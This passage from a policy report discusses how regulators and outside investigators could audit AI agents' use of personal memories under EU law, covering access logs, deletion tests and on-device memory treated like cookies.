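This is a good design because it keeps the content under the purpose it was collected for, but engineers can't see the prompt that made the model crash. They would have to ask for access to the claims log or reproduce the fault with invented data. If the insurer rents the model from another company, it needs a contract that forbids the supplier from storing content and a way to check whether the supplier complies.

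### What an outsider could check

The Irish regulator has said that it will work to ensure companies keep their commitments, but hasn't described how. An outsider has several kinds of evidence to choose from, and each can miss something:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose register | The uses a company admits to | Everything else it does |
| Access records | Which memories it read, when, and for what stated purpose | Reads outside the logging system, false purposes |
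| Inspection of training data | Whether private messages are in it | Summaries that no longer look like messages |
| Deletion test | That a supposedly deleted fact still exists | Copies that don't affect the test answers |

A register of purposes is the easiest record for a regulator to get, since Article 30 of the GDPR already requires most controllers to keep one and show it on request. An inspector can check the company's actual uses of data against it. If the register doesn't list "model training" and the inspector finds customers' emails in a training set, the inspector needs little debate over whether training is compatible with the purpose the emails were collected for.

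Individuals can get some access records too. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why it had been consulted, but generally not the names of the employees who had done so. The insurer's customer could use the same right to ask when and why the agent had read M1.

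CNIL and CIANum would go further and let users see, for each task, which personal data it involved, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged, and in what order. Such a trace could show a customer that an agent opened an old claim during a renewal, which she couldn't tell from the price. But she would have to read the trace, and a busy agent might produce dozens a day.

The company that runs the agent also writes the trace, so if it wants M1 for pricing, it can log the read as "claims". The AEPD recommends an integrity-controlled record of an agent's design, decisions and actions, which makes entries harder to alter later but doesn't stop the company from making a false entry. An inspector could compare the agent's log with the database's count of reads, or ask why "claims" activity rises every month just before renewals go out.

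CNIL and CIANum give the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and can't tell whether the agent's memory still contains it. An investigator could test deletion without the company's cooperation by giving an assistant an invented fact, deleting it, and then asking questions that would bring it up. If the assistant mentions the fact, deletion has failed. The company may still have a copy in a log or a backup even if the assistant doesn't mention it.

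The same approach could test a promise not to train on emails. The investigator would send invented facts to mailboxes connected to an agent, wait for the next model, and try to get it to repeat them. Suppose each planted fact had a 5% chance of resurfacing if the company had trained on it (an invented figure). With 60 independent facts, the chance of finding at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

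The true chance could be far lower, because a model may learn from a message without being able to repeat it. A negative result would therefore be only mildly reassuring, though a positive one would be strong evidence of reuse.

To test for reuse in advertising, an investigator could create pairs of accounts that differ only in one mention of epilepsy and compare the ads they get. This is the same noninterference test, run from outside the company, and it would also require many repetitions.

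CNIL and CIANum want independent evaluations of agents to cover data protection as well as security, preferably with published results. They accept that this would require dedicated staff and money. Without an evaluator who has inside access, outsiders would have only tests that are better at proving violations than compliance.

### Auditing use while keeping less data

When a company records how it uses data, it ends up holding more data. A complete record of every prompt would allow a thorough audit, but it would also be the shadow memory that the AEPD warns about. Deleting everything immediately protects the customer from reuse, but then nobody can check whether reuse took place.

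Much of the conflict disappears if the audit record leaves out the content. For each read, the insurer could store

$$(\text{time},\; \text{id}(m),\; L(m),\; p,\; \text{decision})$$

which gives the memory's number, its purpose label, the task purpose and whether the filter let it through. An auditor can check that $p \in L(m)$ without learning that the customer takes medication. The insurer could keep these entries for longer than M1 itself. After it deletes M1, the log would show only that the agent once read a record with that number for a claim.

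The log entries are still personal data if the insurer can connect the number to her. They can't show whether the label was right, so an auditor would have to check labels by reading a sample of memories before they expire. The entries also wouldn't show that a model reused something already in its context for another task, so the insurer should log which records were present at each model call.

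Some recommended safeguards conflict in the same way. CNIL and CIANum want each agent to have an isolated memory, with separate sessions for different kinds of processing. They also suggest comparing agents' memories to keep the information about a user consistent and up to date. A comparison program would have to read across those boundaries. The insurer could limit the comparison to fields that several purposes share, such as the customer's address, and exclude M1.

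The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, has been drafting guidelines that cover documentation. They interpret Convention 108+, the modernised version of its 1981 data protection treaty. Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the Council asks controllers in its August draft to keep an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow in an agent system. The inventory would help an auditor find a prompt log that a purpose register doesn't mention.

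According to the draft, calling a system an agent shouldn't weaken the roles of controllers and processors. A system may also have processed personal data even if none appears in its first input or final output. An insurer therefore couldn't defend a renewal quote by pointing out that the email to the customer never mentioned epilepsy.

The guidelines would add no new obligations. Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026) describes the May version as a "structured warning" that many familiar design choices fit badly with established principles. The treaty's committee planned to adopt the guidelines at its November 2026 plenary, but there seems to be no public report yet that it did.

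### Keeping memory on the user's device

An operator can't easily reuse memories it never receives. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, write their memories to the user's disk, and some newer phones have a built-in agent that remembers instructions. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies?* that EU law could treat this local memory like cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser.

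Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires the user's consent to store information on their device, or to access information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Zhang and Zhu find that the rule applies when there is information, the user's own device is involved, and the technology stores or accesses the information. Local memory meets all three conditions. Zhang and Zhu add that it also does much of what cookies do, such as recognising a user and personalising a service over time.

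The argument is convincing on the wording, and the exception would usefully link it to purpose. If a user asks her assistant to remember that she prefers aisle seats, storing this is probably necessary for the service she requested. If the provider later reads the same note to choose ads, it can't rely on that exception and would need her consent. This test resembles the compatibility test but is easier to apply, because it depends only on whether the access was necessary for something she asked for.

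Consent may not protect her much in practice, since people tend to click through requests for it, as they do with cookie banners. Zhang and Zhu cite Santos and colleagues' 2020 finding that a valid cookie banner has to meet 22 legal requirements, most of which nobody can properly check. Adding agents to this system would raise compliance costs and complicate an already crowded set of EU laws.

Their most serious worry is that the rule could backfire. If local memory needed another layer of consent, companies might avoid that step by storing memory in the cloud, where they can reuse it more easily. The insurer's customer would then have less control over her information, although she would have fewer banners to click.

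Zhang and Zhu suggest using the Digital Omnibus to prevent this. The proposed Article 88a has exceptions for services the user explicitly requests and for aggregated audience measurement that a controller carries out only for its own use. They would add a recital applying these exceptions to agents' memory. This seems sensible for the note about the aisle seat, provided the recital doesn't let a company describe every later use of the note as part of the service.
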